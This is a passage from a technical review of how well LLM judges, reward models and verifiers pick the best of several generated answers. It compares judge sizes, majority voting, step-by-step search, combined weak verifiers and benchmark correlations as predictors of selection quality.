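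Unlike the other judges, Prometheus-2 has leaderboard scores that come from ratings. When it compared pairs, the 7-billion-parameter version averaged −0.175 and the larger one −0.139. With the rating prompt that awards points for meeting successive criteria, the Prometheus judges produced fewer ties than the others, but this did not improve their selections.

A larger judge also helps much less when it gives ratings than when it compares pairs. On MATH, replacing SFR-Judge 8B with the 70-billion version raised accuracy by 4.2 points on average with pairs, but by only 1.2 points with ratings. On AlpacaEval, the larger judge improved results by about 2 points with pairs but worsened them by 0.6 points with ratings, where it did worse than the smaller judge for all four generators.

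This helps explain why the larger Llama-3 judge improved consensus selection on MT-Bench but not best-of-N, where it also rated one answer at a time. Comparing pairs resembles consensus selection, except that the judge picks the better answer without treating either as a reference. A large judge may well detect differences between two answers that it cannot express in a whole-number score from 1 to 5. The drawback, as in consensus selection, is the computation required.

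Rewriting the prompt did not substitute for using a better judge. Zhou and colleagues changed the prompt for SFR-Judge 8B to put correctness first in maths and code, and the scores dropped slightly on every dataset, though none of the drops was statistically significant.

### Majority voting as a baseline

On GSM8k and MATH, where a program can extract the final answers, majority voting needs no judge at all, and it is hard to beat. These are the average helpfulness scores over the six generators:

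| Method | GSM8k | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Both 8-billion-parameter judges did far worse than the vote. The 70-billion-parameter judges roughly matched it on GSM8k. On MATH, only SFR-Judge 70B clearly beat it, and only with generators of up to 32 billion parameters. Voting was better with the two largest generators.

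Majority voting is a more demanding baseline than greedy decoding for deciding whether to pay for a larger judge. In maths, choosing the most common answer would have provided most of the gain from moving from an 8- to a 70-billion-parameter judge, without using a judge at all. But voting isn't an option for most writing, and it is awkward for code.

### Searching step by step

A judge can also guide beam search. In the method Zhou and colleagues tested, the generator writes ten versions of the first line, the judge keeps five, and the generator continues each in two ways. This repeats for up to ten steps, then the judge picks among the finished answers.

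Qwen2.5-Math-PRM is a 7-billion-parameter *process reward model*, meaning it is trained to score the individual steps of a solution instead of only the finished answer. Across maths and code it scored 0.195, compared with 0.138 for SFR-Judge 70B and 0.132 for Skywork-Critic 70B. The 8-billion-parameter versions of those two judges scored 0.001 and 0.046, respectively. On MATH with Llama-3.1-8B, greedy decoding got 23.9% of problems right, search with SFR-Judge 70B got 34.1%, and search with the process reward model got 42.6%.

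Larger judges again do better than smaller ones from the same family, but training for the specific task matters more than a tenfold difference in size. None of the LLM judges had learned to assess partial answers. When the generator completed each partial answer before it was judged, seven of the ten judges improved in maths, but only five improved in code. The process reward model did fairly well on code even though it was trained only on maths.

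In the last JETTS task, the generator revises its answer up to nine times in response to the judge's written critiques, and the judge then picks the best version. This did not beat the better of greedy decoding and ordinary reranking for any of the six judges that can write critiques. Judge size hardly mattered, as the revised answers reached 94% of the quality of the better alternative with SFR-Judge 8B and 95% with the 70-billion-parameter version. The researchers read over a hundred critiques and found that judges tended to praise wrong answers for being easy to follow, or to object to minor matters of style in correct ones.

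### Why RewardBench hides the difference

In JETTS, Skywork-Critic 8B had a recovery of 19%, against 31% for the 70-billion version. On RewardBench, the benchmark of fixed answer pairs, the 8B model is only about 4 percentage points less accurate. Most users judging by RewardBench alone would sensibly choose the smaller model, because it costs about a ninth as much to run.

Zhou and colleagues think the difference probably comes from how RewardBench builds its pairs. The two answers in a pair come from different generators, so they often differ in style and formatting, and a judge can pick the better one by recognising the stronger model's style. In JETTS, all the candidates come from the same generator and look much alike, so the judge has to rely mostly on content. Small judges seem to be nearly as good as large ones at comparing answers from different generators but clearly worse at comparing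 answers from the same generator, which is what selection requires.

Arithmetic may also explain part of the gap, since a small rise in pairwise accuracy can correspond to a much larger rise in recovery, as in the bell-curve model.

### Reasoning judges and the code result

The judges in JETTS date from 2024, and most of them write a short critique or none before the verdict. Later judges reason at greater length, and their developers often train them with reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts.

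In maths, this has changed the picture considerably. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, trained judges called FARE on 2.5 million examples, and report that the 20-billion version came close to the oracle when reranking answers to MATH. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Length Scaling*, followed the JETTS procedure with ten candidates from Llama-3.1-8B and several judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters:

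| Judge | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| SFR-Judge 70B (original JETTS result) | 36.7% |
| FARE-8B | 35.2% |
| RM-R1 | 37.7% |
| Mix-GRM 8B | 43.2% |

If the candidates were as good as the original ones, Mix-GRM recovered about two thirds of the headroom, compared with just under half for the 70-billion-parameter judge from 2024. For questions with a correct answer, Mix-GRM learned to solve the problem before comparing the candidates. The FARE team avoided this because a judge that reaches a wrong solution may reject a correct candidate. On MATH, solving first seems to have been worth the risk, though the two judges differ in other ways.

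Judges were weakest on code in JETTS, and other work from that period also found them weak in this area. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that models with tens of billions of parameters couldn't judge code adequately, and that even GPT-4-turbo, the best judge tested, frequently misjudged whether code was correct. Mix-GRM was the most accurate of the small judges on MBPP+ and BigCodeBench, as well as in maths, but this ranking alone doesn't show that judges have become good at judging code.

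Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JURIST*, provide more direct evidence. They trained a judge with only 1.7 billion parameters, also called JURIST, to reason about two programs and pick the better one, using tests to check its verdicts during training. The judge cannot run the tests when it selects. They then compared it with much larger judges on 131 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, with four candidates per problem from DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale:

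| Judge | Problems solved | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 76.0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek GRM 16B | 83.2% | 65% |
| JURIST 1.7B | 84.7% | 79% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.5% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.3% | 94% |
| Oracle | 87.0% | 100% |

By comparison, Skywork-Critic 70B, the best judge of code in JETTS, recovered roughly a quarter of the headroom. The problems and generators differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is too large to dismiss. Current judges can pick out working code, at least on problems of this kind.

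It is harder to tell from these results whether a *larger* judge picks better code, because the choice mattered on only about 31 of the 131 problems. All four candidates were correct on about 83 problems, and none was correct on 17. Sonnet solved two more problems than JURIST and one more than Haiku. Judging with the Claude models cost between 273 and 463 times as much as judging with JURIST, but JURIST had the advantage of training on earlier problems from the same source.

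The gains also varied with the generator and the dataset. JURIST's solve rate was 6.1 points higher than the 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek judge's with candidates from o4-mini, but only 1.5 points higher with candidates from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. On BigCodeBench, JURIST beat a 7-billion-parameter process reward model by 0.7 points.

*Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to choose among candidates. The model consistently beat majority voting, which most judges in JETTS could not do, and sometimes beat much larger models. But the gains from training were smaller and less reliable in code than in maths.

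## How problem difficulty, generator strength and extra judging computation change the gain

In JETTS, the same judge could improve one generator's answers and do nothing for another's. According to the accept-or-reject formula, the gain depends on how many candidates are correct and on how often the judge accepts correct candidates (the TPR) and wrong ones (the FPR). *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with JETTS, measured how these two rates change with the problem and the generator.

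The study used 15 models, each as both a generator and a verifier: GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The 4,444 problems covered maths, college-level knowledge and reasoning in plain language, and all had known answers that the verifiers didn't see. Every generator wrote 64 answers to each problem, and a problem's difficulty was measured by the average share of correct answers across the 15 models. Each verifier then read eight answers per problem from each generator, half of them correct where possible. It reasoned about each answer and judged it correct or incorrect.

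### Which mistakes judges make

Harder problems mainly made the verifiers reject more correct answers, while the rate at which they accepted wrong answers showed no clear trend. This is probably because verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare results. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with the same five colours of ball. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to match again. Qwen2.5-3B correctly answered 1/3, but GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and rejected Qwen's answer. In 39% of its wrongful rejections on hard problems, GPT-4o had made a mistake in its own solution.

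A stronger generator mainly made the verifiers accept more wrong answers. When verifying maths, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The comparison used problems on which every generator had given at least one wrong answer, so the difference isn't due to the stronger model failing only on harder problems.

Another of the paper's examples shows how this happens. Two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the problem asks for the probability that the sum is even, which is 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but then added up all of them, including the case where the sum is odd, and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B, the verifier, noticed the contradiction and worked out 13/18. GPT-4o overlooked the case where both people pick 2, but reasoned consistently from there to 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B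 accepted that answer, although it had solved the same problem correctly when checking Llama's. Across the generators, contradictions, basic calculation errors and missing final answers became rarer as generator strength increased, which leaves the verifier with fewer easy clues.

Part of the trend may come from errors in the answer keys. If a key is wrong, a generator's correct answer is counted as a mistake, and so is a verifier's decision to accept it. Strong generators make few real mistakes, so these cases would make up a larger share of their recorded ones. Wrong keys probably can't explain a drop from 68% to 17%, but they could make the drop look larger than it is.

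#### When a stronger verifier helps

Overall, models that solved more problems were also better verifiers. Zhou and colleagues measured verification with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Guessing scores 0.5. The relationship between solving and verifying was nearly linear for problems of medium difficulty, with a correlation above 0.9.

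On hard maths problems, which the models solved 10–30% of the time on average, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 0.65 as verifiers got stronger. The researchers attribute this to even the best of these models being unable to solve such problems reliably enough to check them. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B could both solve nearly everything, but their balanced accuracy still differed by about 0.1. A model that can solve a problem may therefore still miss mistakes in another model's solution.

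On hard reasoning problems, the verifiers did worse than guessing. A verifier that always gets a question wrong will reject every correct answer and accept a wrong answer whenever the generator has made the same mistake. Some of these questions have only three possible answers, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B are well behind current models, so the exact rates are out of date, but the trends may last longer. The trends also held for Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, and for versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B that reason at length before giving a verdict. Unlike the ordinary models, the reasoning versions got better at catching mistakes as problems became easier, but they too caught fewer mistakes from stronger generators.

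### What this does to selection

In the accept-or-reject formula, a stronger generator has a larger share of correct candidates, but the judge's error rates stay the same. In the measurements, the FPR also rises with generator strength, which can greatly reduce the gain. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and has Qwen2.5-72B's FPRs of 0.32 on Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 0.83 on Qwen3-32B's. On problems that each generator solves half the time, verification would raise Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 50% to 76%, but Qwen3-32B's only to 55%. If the FPR were the same for both generators, the gains would be equal.

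The judge would have to reject four times as many of Qwen3-32B's wrong answers to give it the same gain as Llama. Upgrading the generator can therefore cancel the benefit of upgrading the judge, even on problems with plenty of room for improvement.

Zhou and colleagues tested selection by having a verifier check all 64 answers, then computing the accuracy of those it accepted. This is the expected accuracy of an accepted answer picked at random, the same quantity as in the formula. If the verifier rejected every answer, they used the generator's ordinary accuracy.

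With GPT-4o as the verifier, weak and medium generators gained the most. On 181 maths problems that the models solved 70–80% of the time on average, verification cut Gemma2-27B's accuracy lead over Gemma2-9B by about three quarters, from 10.3 points to 2.5. Across all problems in a domain, verification in most cases closed 30–50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger generator.

A weaker generator with a good judge can therefore replace a better generator in some cases. On the same 181 problems, Qwen3-4B reached 93.8% accuracy alone and 95.4% with GPT-4o checking its answers, slightly more than the 95.2% that GPT-4o achieved by answering the problems itself. GPT-4o wrote 193 tokens on average as a verifier and 482 as a generator. A verifier also has to read the answers, which averaged 551 tokens, so the saving in computation is smaller than the difference in tokens written.

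#### A small verifier in place of GPT-4o

The researchers then compared GPT-4o as a verifier with Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o's advantage was largest on problems of intermediate difficulty, as the formula predicts, and narrowed on very easy and very hard ones. Both verifiers reliably recognised correct answers on easy problems, and neither judged well on the hardest. The advantage also narrowed for strong generators, because both verifiers missed most of the generators' mistakes.

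In most of these cases, neither verifier helps much, so they don't show that the small verifier is good enough. On very easy and very hard problems, verification added at most about 10 points with either verifier, and for the strongest generator the gain never exceeded about 10 points at any difficulty. Choosing the small verifier in these cases saves money, but using no verifier might save more.

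Zhou and colleagues suggest choosing between two judges by measuring the balanced accuracy of each on a labelled sample of the generator's own answers. When they tried this on half of the problems, it led to the right choice for the other half. GPT-4o was hardly better than Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest problems and added little to the final accuracy there. It was clearly better on somewhat easier problems, where it added much more.

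### Filters of known strength

Replacing one judge with another changes several things at once. In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of the filter directly. They used 28 programming problems that Qwen3-8B solved occasionally but less than 70% of the time. For each problem, they chose small sets of tests that rejected about 25%, 50% or 75% of the model's wrong programs. They also tried no filter, the problem's public tests, its private tests and the full set of tests. These filters stand in for judges with a known FPR, though they aren't language models.

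Under the accept-or-reject formula, each equal improvement in the filter raises accuracy by more than the one before. If 20% of programs are correct and the filter never rejects a correct one, then rejecting 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the wrong ones gives an accuracy of 25%, 33%, 50% or 100%. Slightly improving a mediocre judge may therefore bring little benefit, while eliminating the last few mistakes raises accuracy a lot.

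In the experiment, plain filtering did worse as the filter weakened, and drawing more samples helped mainly when the filter was strong. Majority voting also declined, although it could use the agreement between programs as well as the filter. (The vote groups programs by their outputs on the same inputs.)

Voting can work without a judge when the correct program is the most common one. This was true of all ten problems that Qwen3-8B solved at least 43% of the time, and of none of the other 18, which it solved 30% of the time or less. Voting accuracy dropped sharply when the correct program was the second most common, and voting failed when it was third or lower. A judge can add the most on problems where the correct program is not the most common, if it can recognise the right answer.

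Yoshiyama and colleagues mainly tested a way to do without a judge. In their method, the model invents easier problems related to the target, with tests it can run, and trains on them. Without a filter, this raised accuracy by 35 percentage points, but it barely helped on problems the model solved less than 10% of the time. On those, sampling many programs and applying a strong filter still worked better.

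### Combining many weak judges

A developer can also improve judging without making any single judge larger. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes Weaver, which combines 33 reward models and LLM judges, mostly with 7 to 72 billion parameters. These verifiers vary widely in quality, so a plain average gives bad ones as much influence as good ones.

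With enough labelled answers, one could measure each verifier's error rates and weight it accordingly. Weaver estimates these rates mostly from how often the verifiers agree. It first turns every score into a yes or a no. If two verifiers i and j make independent mistakes, the chance that both accept a random answer is

$$P(\text{both accept}) = p\,\text{TPR}_i\,\text{TPR}_j + (1-p)\,\text{FPR}_i\,\text{FPR}_j$$

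where p is the share of correct answers. Anyone can count how often two verifiers both accept an answer, without knowing which answers are correct. With many pairs there are more equations than unknown error rates, and Weaver searches for the rates that fit best.

Suppose half of the answers are correct, and each of three verifiers is as accurate on correct answers as on wrong ones. The first agrees with the second 66% of the time and with the third 58% of the time, and the second and third agree 54% of the time. Accuracies of 90%, 70% and 60% would produce these agreement rates, but so would 10%, 30% and 40%, because reversing every verdict doesn't change how often the verifiers agree. Weaver therefore has to assume that most of its verifiers are better than chance.

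It then scores an answer with the rule behind the accept-or-reject formula, applied once per verifier:

$$\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})} = \frac{p}{1-p}\prod_{k\ \text{accepts}}\frac{\text{TPR}_k}{\text{FPR}_k}\prod_{k\ \text{rejects}}\frac{1-\text{TPR}_k}{1-\text{FPR}_k}$$

A verifier that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often multiplies the odds by 1, so it has no influence. The answer with the highest odds is selected.

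The method still needs some labels to estimate p and to decide what score counts as a yes. Saad-Falcon and colleagues labelled all the answers to about 1% of the questions (5 to 10 per dataset). They also removed verifiers that accepted or rejected nearly everything, which raised average accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2% in one test.

#### Results

Llama-3.3-70B wrote 100 candidates for each question. The datasets were competition maths (MATH500), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and two sets of exam questions from many subjects. Recovery here comes from the averages over all four:

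| Selection method | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% | 0% |
| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% | 16% |
| Top reward model on RewardBench | 78.2% | 49.7% | 86.0% | 77.0% | 19% |
| Plain average of the top ten | 75.4% | 41.3% | 88.1% | 71.4% | 3% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% | 82% |
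| Oracle | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 100% |

These gains are very large, even though no single verifier in the collection was much larger than the generator. Weaver's weights explain only part of the gains. When Weaver and a plain average used the same verifiers, Weaver led by 2.4 to 10.1 points, compared with its average lead of almost 19 points over the plain average of the top ten. The rest presumably comes from using a better set of verifiers.

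Learning from agreement worked far better than learning from the few available labels. Logistic regression trained on labels for 1% of the questions reached 70.5% on MATH500, which is worse than picking an answer at random.

Combining verifiers works best when their mistakes differ. The average correlation between the scores of Weaver's verifiers was only about 0.03, whereas the errors of Kohli's nine judges had a correlation of 0.39. The figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that Weaver had much more independent noise to average out. Such a low correlation also implies that the typical verifier was poor, since each verifier's correlation with correctness would be around 0.17 if their mistakes were independent. Gains still shrank as more verifiers were added, which the researchers attribute to shared mistakes on hard questions.

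The GPQA result is somewhat doubtful. Iyengar's figure for Weaver on graduate-level science questions was about 43%, far below the 72.1% here and no better than the table's figure for a random pick. Different candidates or verifiers could explain some of the difference. The two sets of results broadly agree on competition maths.

Weaver also recovered a smaller share of the possible gain with smaller models. With Llama-3.1-8B as the generator and verifiers of at most 8 billion parameters, it raised average accuracy from 47% to 70%. This absolute gain was slightly larger than with the 70-billion-parameter generator, but the oracle's accuracy was 97%, so Weaver recovered only about 45% of the possible gain. Both the generator and the verifiers changed, so it is unclear how much of the drop was due to weaker judging. Part of the extra room for improvement also comes from the multiple-choice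 format, where 100 attempts will usually include the right letter by luck.

#### A cheaper copy

Running 33 verifiers on 100 answers takes 3,300 calls per question. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore trained a model with only 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's scores from the question and the answer, and it kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy. They report that this cut judging computation by up to 99.97%. Total computation per question fell by about 97%, from 35.35 to 1.01 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of arithmetic operations). The two percentages are consistent if the totals include writing the answers.

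For each dataset, the small model was trained on 80% of the questions and tested on the other 20%. It can therefore replace a compute-intensive set of judges on types of question it was trained on, but the result doesn't show that it can judge new types equally well.

### Adding a small judge to a majority vote

Many users can't run 33 verifiers, even once. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked what a single scorer that needs little compute could add to majority voting. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model to score correct answers to maths problems above wrong ones, using answers from ten different models.

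The simplest way to combine scores with votes is *weighted voting*, which adds up the scores of all candidates that reach the same final answer and picks the answer with the largest total. The other method they tested, *pessimistic verification*, takes the average score for each final answer and subtracts a penalty if few candidates support it:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a\left(\bar r_a - \alpha\,\frac{\ln N}{n_a+1}\right)$$

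Here r̄_a is the average score of the candidates that reach answer a, n_a is the number of those candidates, and α sets the size of the penalty. The researchers used α = 0.5.

Suppose 32 candidates give three different answers. The first answer comes from 21 candidates with an average score of 0.25, the second from ten with an average of 0.60, and the third from one with a score of 0.95. Majority voting picks the first answer, and best-of-N picks the third because its candidate has the highest individual score. Weighted voting adds up the scores for each answer and picks the second, whose total is 6.0, compared with 5.25 for the first and 0.95 for the third. Pessimistic verification also picks the second, with values of 0.17, 0.44 and 0.08 for the three answers.

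The generator was a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. AIME is a US maths competition. These are the results with 32 candidates:

| Selection method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Majority vote | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Best-of-N | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
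| Weighted voting | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

Best-of-N lost to the majority vote on all three maths datasets. On AIME, it trailed the vote slightly with few candidates and by a wide margin with many. Its accuracy eventually fell as the number of candidates grew, which Cobbe and colleagues had also found with their verifier. The two combined methods kept improving up to 128 candidates and stayed ahead of the vote for generators from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

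A judge that is too weak to choose an answer alone can still improve a weighted vote, because it only has to favour correct answers on average. In best-of-N, the answer it scores highest has to be correct.

The improvement over plain voting is small, though. An AIME competition has 30 problems, so a lead of 2.5 points is less than one problem. Montgomery and colleagues report margins of error narrower than this lead, but they calculated them by redrawing the candidates, which doesn't account for the small number of problems. The scorer had trained only on maths, but it still added about 2 points to the vote on GPQA's science questions. This is encouraging because V and colleagues describe scorers of this kind as needing little computation but limited to a narrow domain.

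### Judges that reason longer or vote repeatedly

The scorer's main rival in that study was Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter verifier that reasons at length about each answer. It can check the same answer several times and average the verdicts. Montgomery and colleagues combined it with pessimistic verification too, so it also benefited from agreement among the candidates. These are the costs for 32 candidates on AIME 2025:

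| Step | Arithmetic operations | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the answers | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1,434 s |
| Scoring with the 1.5B model | 0.04 × 10¹⁶ | 1.7 s |
| Checking once with Heimdall | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ | – |
| Checking twice with Heimdall | – | 3,424 s |

Checking each answer once with Heimdall takes about 76 times as many operations as scoring it with the small model, because Heimdall is larger and also writes out its reasoning. By a rough calculation, a 32-billion-parameter model that only read the answers would need about 21 times as many operations as the 1.5-billion one, so the reasoning multiplies that number by about another 3.6. Size is therefore the larger factor in the number of operations, but reasoning is the larger factor in waiting time. Reading the answers with a 32-billion model should take around 35 seconds, compared with roughly 1,700 for one round of reasoning, because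 a model reads many words at once but writes them one at a time.

With a fixed budget, using this reasoning means sampling fewer candidates. At 13.8 minutes per problem, pessimistic or weighted voting with the small scorer was up to 15.3 points more accurate than Heimdall, but this gap depends heavily on the budget. By the study's timings, Heimdall could check only two candidates in that time, while the small scorer could rank about 16. At 15.7 minutes, Heimdall could check four, and the gap was only 2.8 points.

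Montgomery and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis by Singhi and colleagues, in which verifiers that write out their reasoning needed up to eight times as much computation to match a majority vote. Even with 128 times as much, they were only slightly better. A vote is hard to improve on because the judge must keep the majority answer when it is right and find the correct minority answer when the majority is wrong.

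Extra judging by the generator itself can also bring almost no gain. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested an elaborate form of self-checking, in which the model rewrites each answer as a formal proof, looks for errors step by step and compares the answers with one another. With 100 candidates from Llama-3.3-70B, this never beat a single answer by more than 0.2 points on any of the four datasets. Having the same model check different aspects of each answer and count the approvals did somewhat better, with a recovery of about 13%, but was still slightly worse than a majority vote.

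They also compared two ways of adding judging calls in Weaver. Asking the same verifier again, with a different prompt or at a higher temperature, helped modestly, and adding different verifiers helped more. This fits the averaging model and Iyengar's results for nine-call votes on competition maths.

Reasoning judges can still be worth the extra computation. On AIME 2025, Heimdall used computation most efficiently with two checks per answer, and it overtook the small scorer once the budget exceeded 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations. At that budget, Heimdall can check only about eight candidates while the small scorer can rank about 34, yet the two perform equally well. Heimdall pulls ahead at larger budgets because additional candidates help less and less.

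## Whether a judge's benchmark score predicts how well it selects

Few users can try every available judge on their own prompts, so most choose one by a published number, such as its accuracy on a benchmark or its correlation with trusted ratings. In JETTS, a small difference in RewardBench score went with a large difference in recovery, which is one reason to be cautious about such numbers. Two studies that looked at the question more directly seem to contradict each other. Landesberg found that a judge with a moderate correlation recovered only a fifth of the headroom, while Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that benchmark scores predicted best-of-N results very well.

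### Why a decent correlation can go with poor selection

Landesberg took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare anonymous chatbots. Each prompt had four candidate answers. Two came from Llama-3.3-70B with identical instructions, one from the same model with different instructions, and one from a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. The judge, identified in the paper as GPT-5, scored each answer separately from 0 to 100. Landesberg treated a stored label between 0 and 1 as each answer's true quality.

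| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall correlation between scores and labels | 0.47 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 |
| Pairs of candidates with the same score | 67% |
| Prompts where the judge chose the best candidate | 31.6% (25% by chance) |
| Recovery | 21.0% |

The overall correlation pools all 20,000 answers, and most of it comes from differences between prompts, which account for 81% of the variance in the labels and 74% of the variance in the judge's scores. Some prompts get good answers from every model, while others are so vague or difficult that every answer is poor. A judge can detect these differences without being able to tell which of the four answers to a given prompt is best.

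The two sources of agreement add up exactly:

$$r_{\text{overall}} = r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{B_J B_L} + r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-B_J)(1-B_L)}$$

Here B_J and B_L are the shares of variance that lie between prompts, for the judge and the labels. With Landesberg's figures, the second term is 0.27 × 0.22, or about 0.06. The other 0.41 of the overall correlation comes from agreement about which prompts get good answers, which is useless for selection. The overall correlation would fall only from 0.47 to 0.41 if the judge lost all ability to tell candidates apart, and would rise only to about 0.63 if it ranked them perfectly and the variance shares stayed the same.

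The possible gain from selection was also small. Other results in the paper imply that a random pick scored about 76 points out of 100, the judge's pick 78 and the oracle's pick 85, so even perfect selection would have added only about 9 points over a random pick.

For each prompt, the dataset also has a fifth answer from a model told to be unhelpful. Adding it raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, with no change to the judge. The selected answers were probably almost the same as before, since the judge preferred an ordinary answer to the bad one 98% of the time. Recovery rose because a random pick now landed on the bad answer one time in five. Recovery therefore depends on the candidates as well as the judge, and even this measure can make a judge look better than it is if some candidates are obviously bad.

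### Five judges on the same prompts

Landesberg then tested five named judges on a sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tied pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 25% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 60% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 58% | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 61% | 18.6% |

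Recovery stays close to the within-prompt correlation, as the bell-curve model predicts. With 500 prompts, the largest gap between the two, for Claude Sonnet 4, could easily be due to chance. Landesberg suggests that best-of-4 selection becomes useful in practice at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4, which three of the five judges reach.

Accuracy on pairs, leaving out ties, would have been a worse guide. When Claude Sonnet 4 gave two answers different scores, it agreed with the labels 78% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2 recovered 22 points more of the headroom, largely because it tied far fewer pairs. If each tie counts as half a correct verdict, GPT-5.2's accuracy is about 70% and Claude Sonnet 4's is 61%.

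### What produced the labels

These results depend on labels that almost certainly came from GPT-5, not from human raters. Landesberg doesn't say who or what produced them, but the source of the prompts and the five kinds of answer match an earlier dataset in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), where GPT-5 produced the labels and the much cheaper GPT-4.1-nano was the judge. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) reanalysed a public sample of that dataset and reports the same roles for the two models.

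This is a problem for the main result because the later paper names the same version of GPT-5 as the judge. Either GPT-5 agreed very poorly with its own labels, or the scores came from GPT-4.1-nano. The second seems more likely. In a side test with labels from GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1-nano had an overall correlation of 0.49 and a within-prompt correlation of 0.29, very close to the main result. When GPT-5 judged candidates in a separate test of 40 prompts, it recovered 79.8%. The paper also lists the judge's temperature as 0, a setting that Landesberg and Narayan say was unavailable for GPT-5 when they ran their experiment.

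Neither paper confirms this. The argument about correlations holds whichever model gave the scores, but the 21% figure is not a reliable estimate of how well GPT-5 selects.

The labels could also favour GPT-5.2 in the comparison of five judges, assuming Landesberg used the same labels there. GPT-5.2 is closely related to GPT-5, and the study of preference leakage found that judges favour answers from models trained on the output of a model related to the judge. Shared preferences could similarly raise a judge's agreement with the labels. OpenAI's models show no clear general advantage, since GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 did about equally well. GPT-5.2 is also the newest of the five, so it may simply be the best judge. Human ratings of the selected answers would be needed to tell how much of its lead comes from better judging.

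### Whether removing ties helps

One remedy for ties is to ask the judge which of two answers is better. Landesberg had GPT-5 do this for 7,000 pairs and compared its choices with those implied by scoring each answer separately. Ties fell from 60% to 4%, and recovery in best-of-2 selection rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. For 3,662 pairs, the separate scores tied although the labels differed. Direct comparison nearly always produced a winner for these pairs, and it was the right one 78.5% of the time. Accuracy ranged from 66% when the two answers were close in quality to 94% when they were far apart.

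If GPT-4.1-nano gave the separate scores and GPT-5 made the comparisons, much of this improvement comes from using a better judge. A stricter test avoids the problem by having one judge do both tasks. It used four candidates per prompt and compared all six pairs:

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery with separate scores | Recovery with all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
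| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

Comparing pairs did worse for both judges and used more than twice as many tokens, but the samples are tiny. The 5,000-prompt estimate of recovery has a margin of error of about 2 points, which would grow to roughly 16 points with 100 prompts and 25 with 40. JETTS found the opposite with far more data, but its judges had mostly been trained to compare pairs. These results therefore don't establish whether comparing pairs helps or hurts when the judge is a general-purpose model.

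The same caution applies to the experiment that most resembles ordinary best-of-N selection. Llama-3.3-70B wrote four answers to each of 24 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini selected one, and GPT-5.2 provided the labels. The overall correlation was 0.70, the within-prompt correlation was 0.29, and the recovery was 2.2%. By the same rough calculation, the margin of error on the recovery is about 30 points, so the true effect could be anything from mild harm to a useful gain. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 43.6%, 26.2% and 2.2% in three of Landesberg's tests. Some of that variation is noise, and some probably arises because candidates are harder to tell apart when one model writes them all.

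#### Finer scales, repeated scores and recalibration

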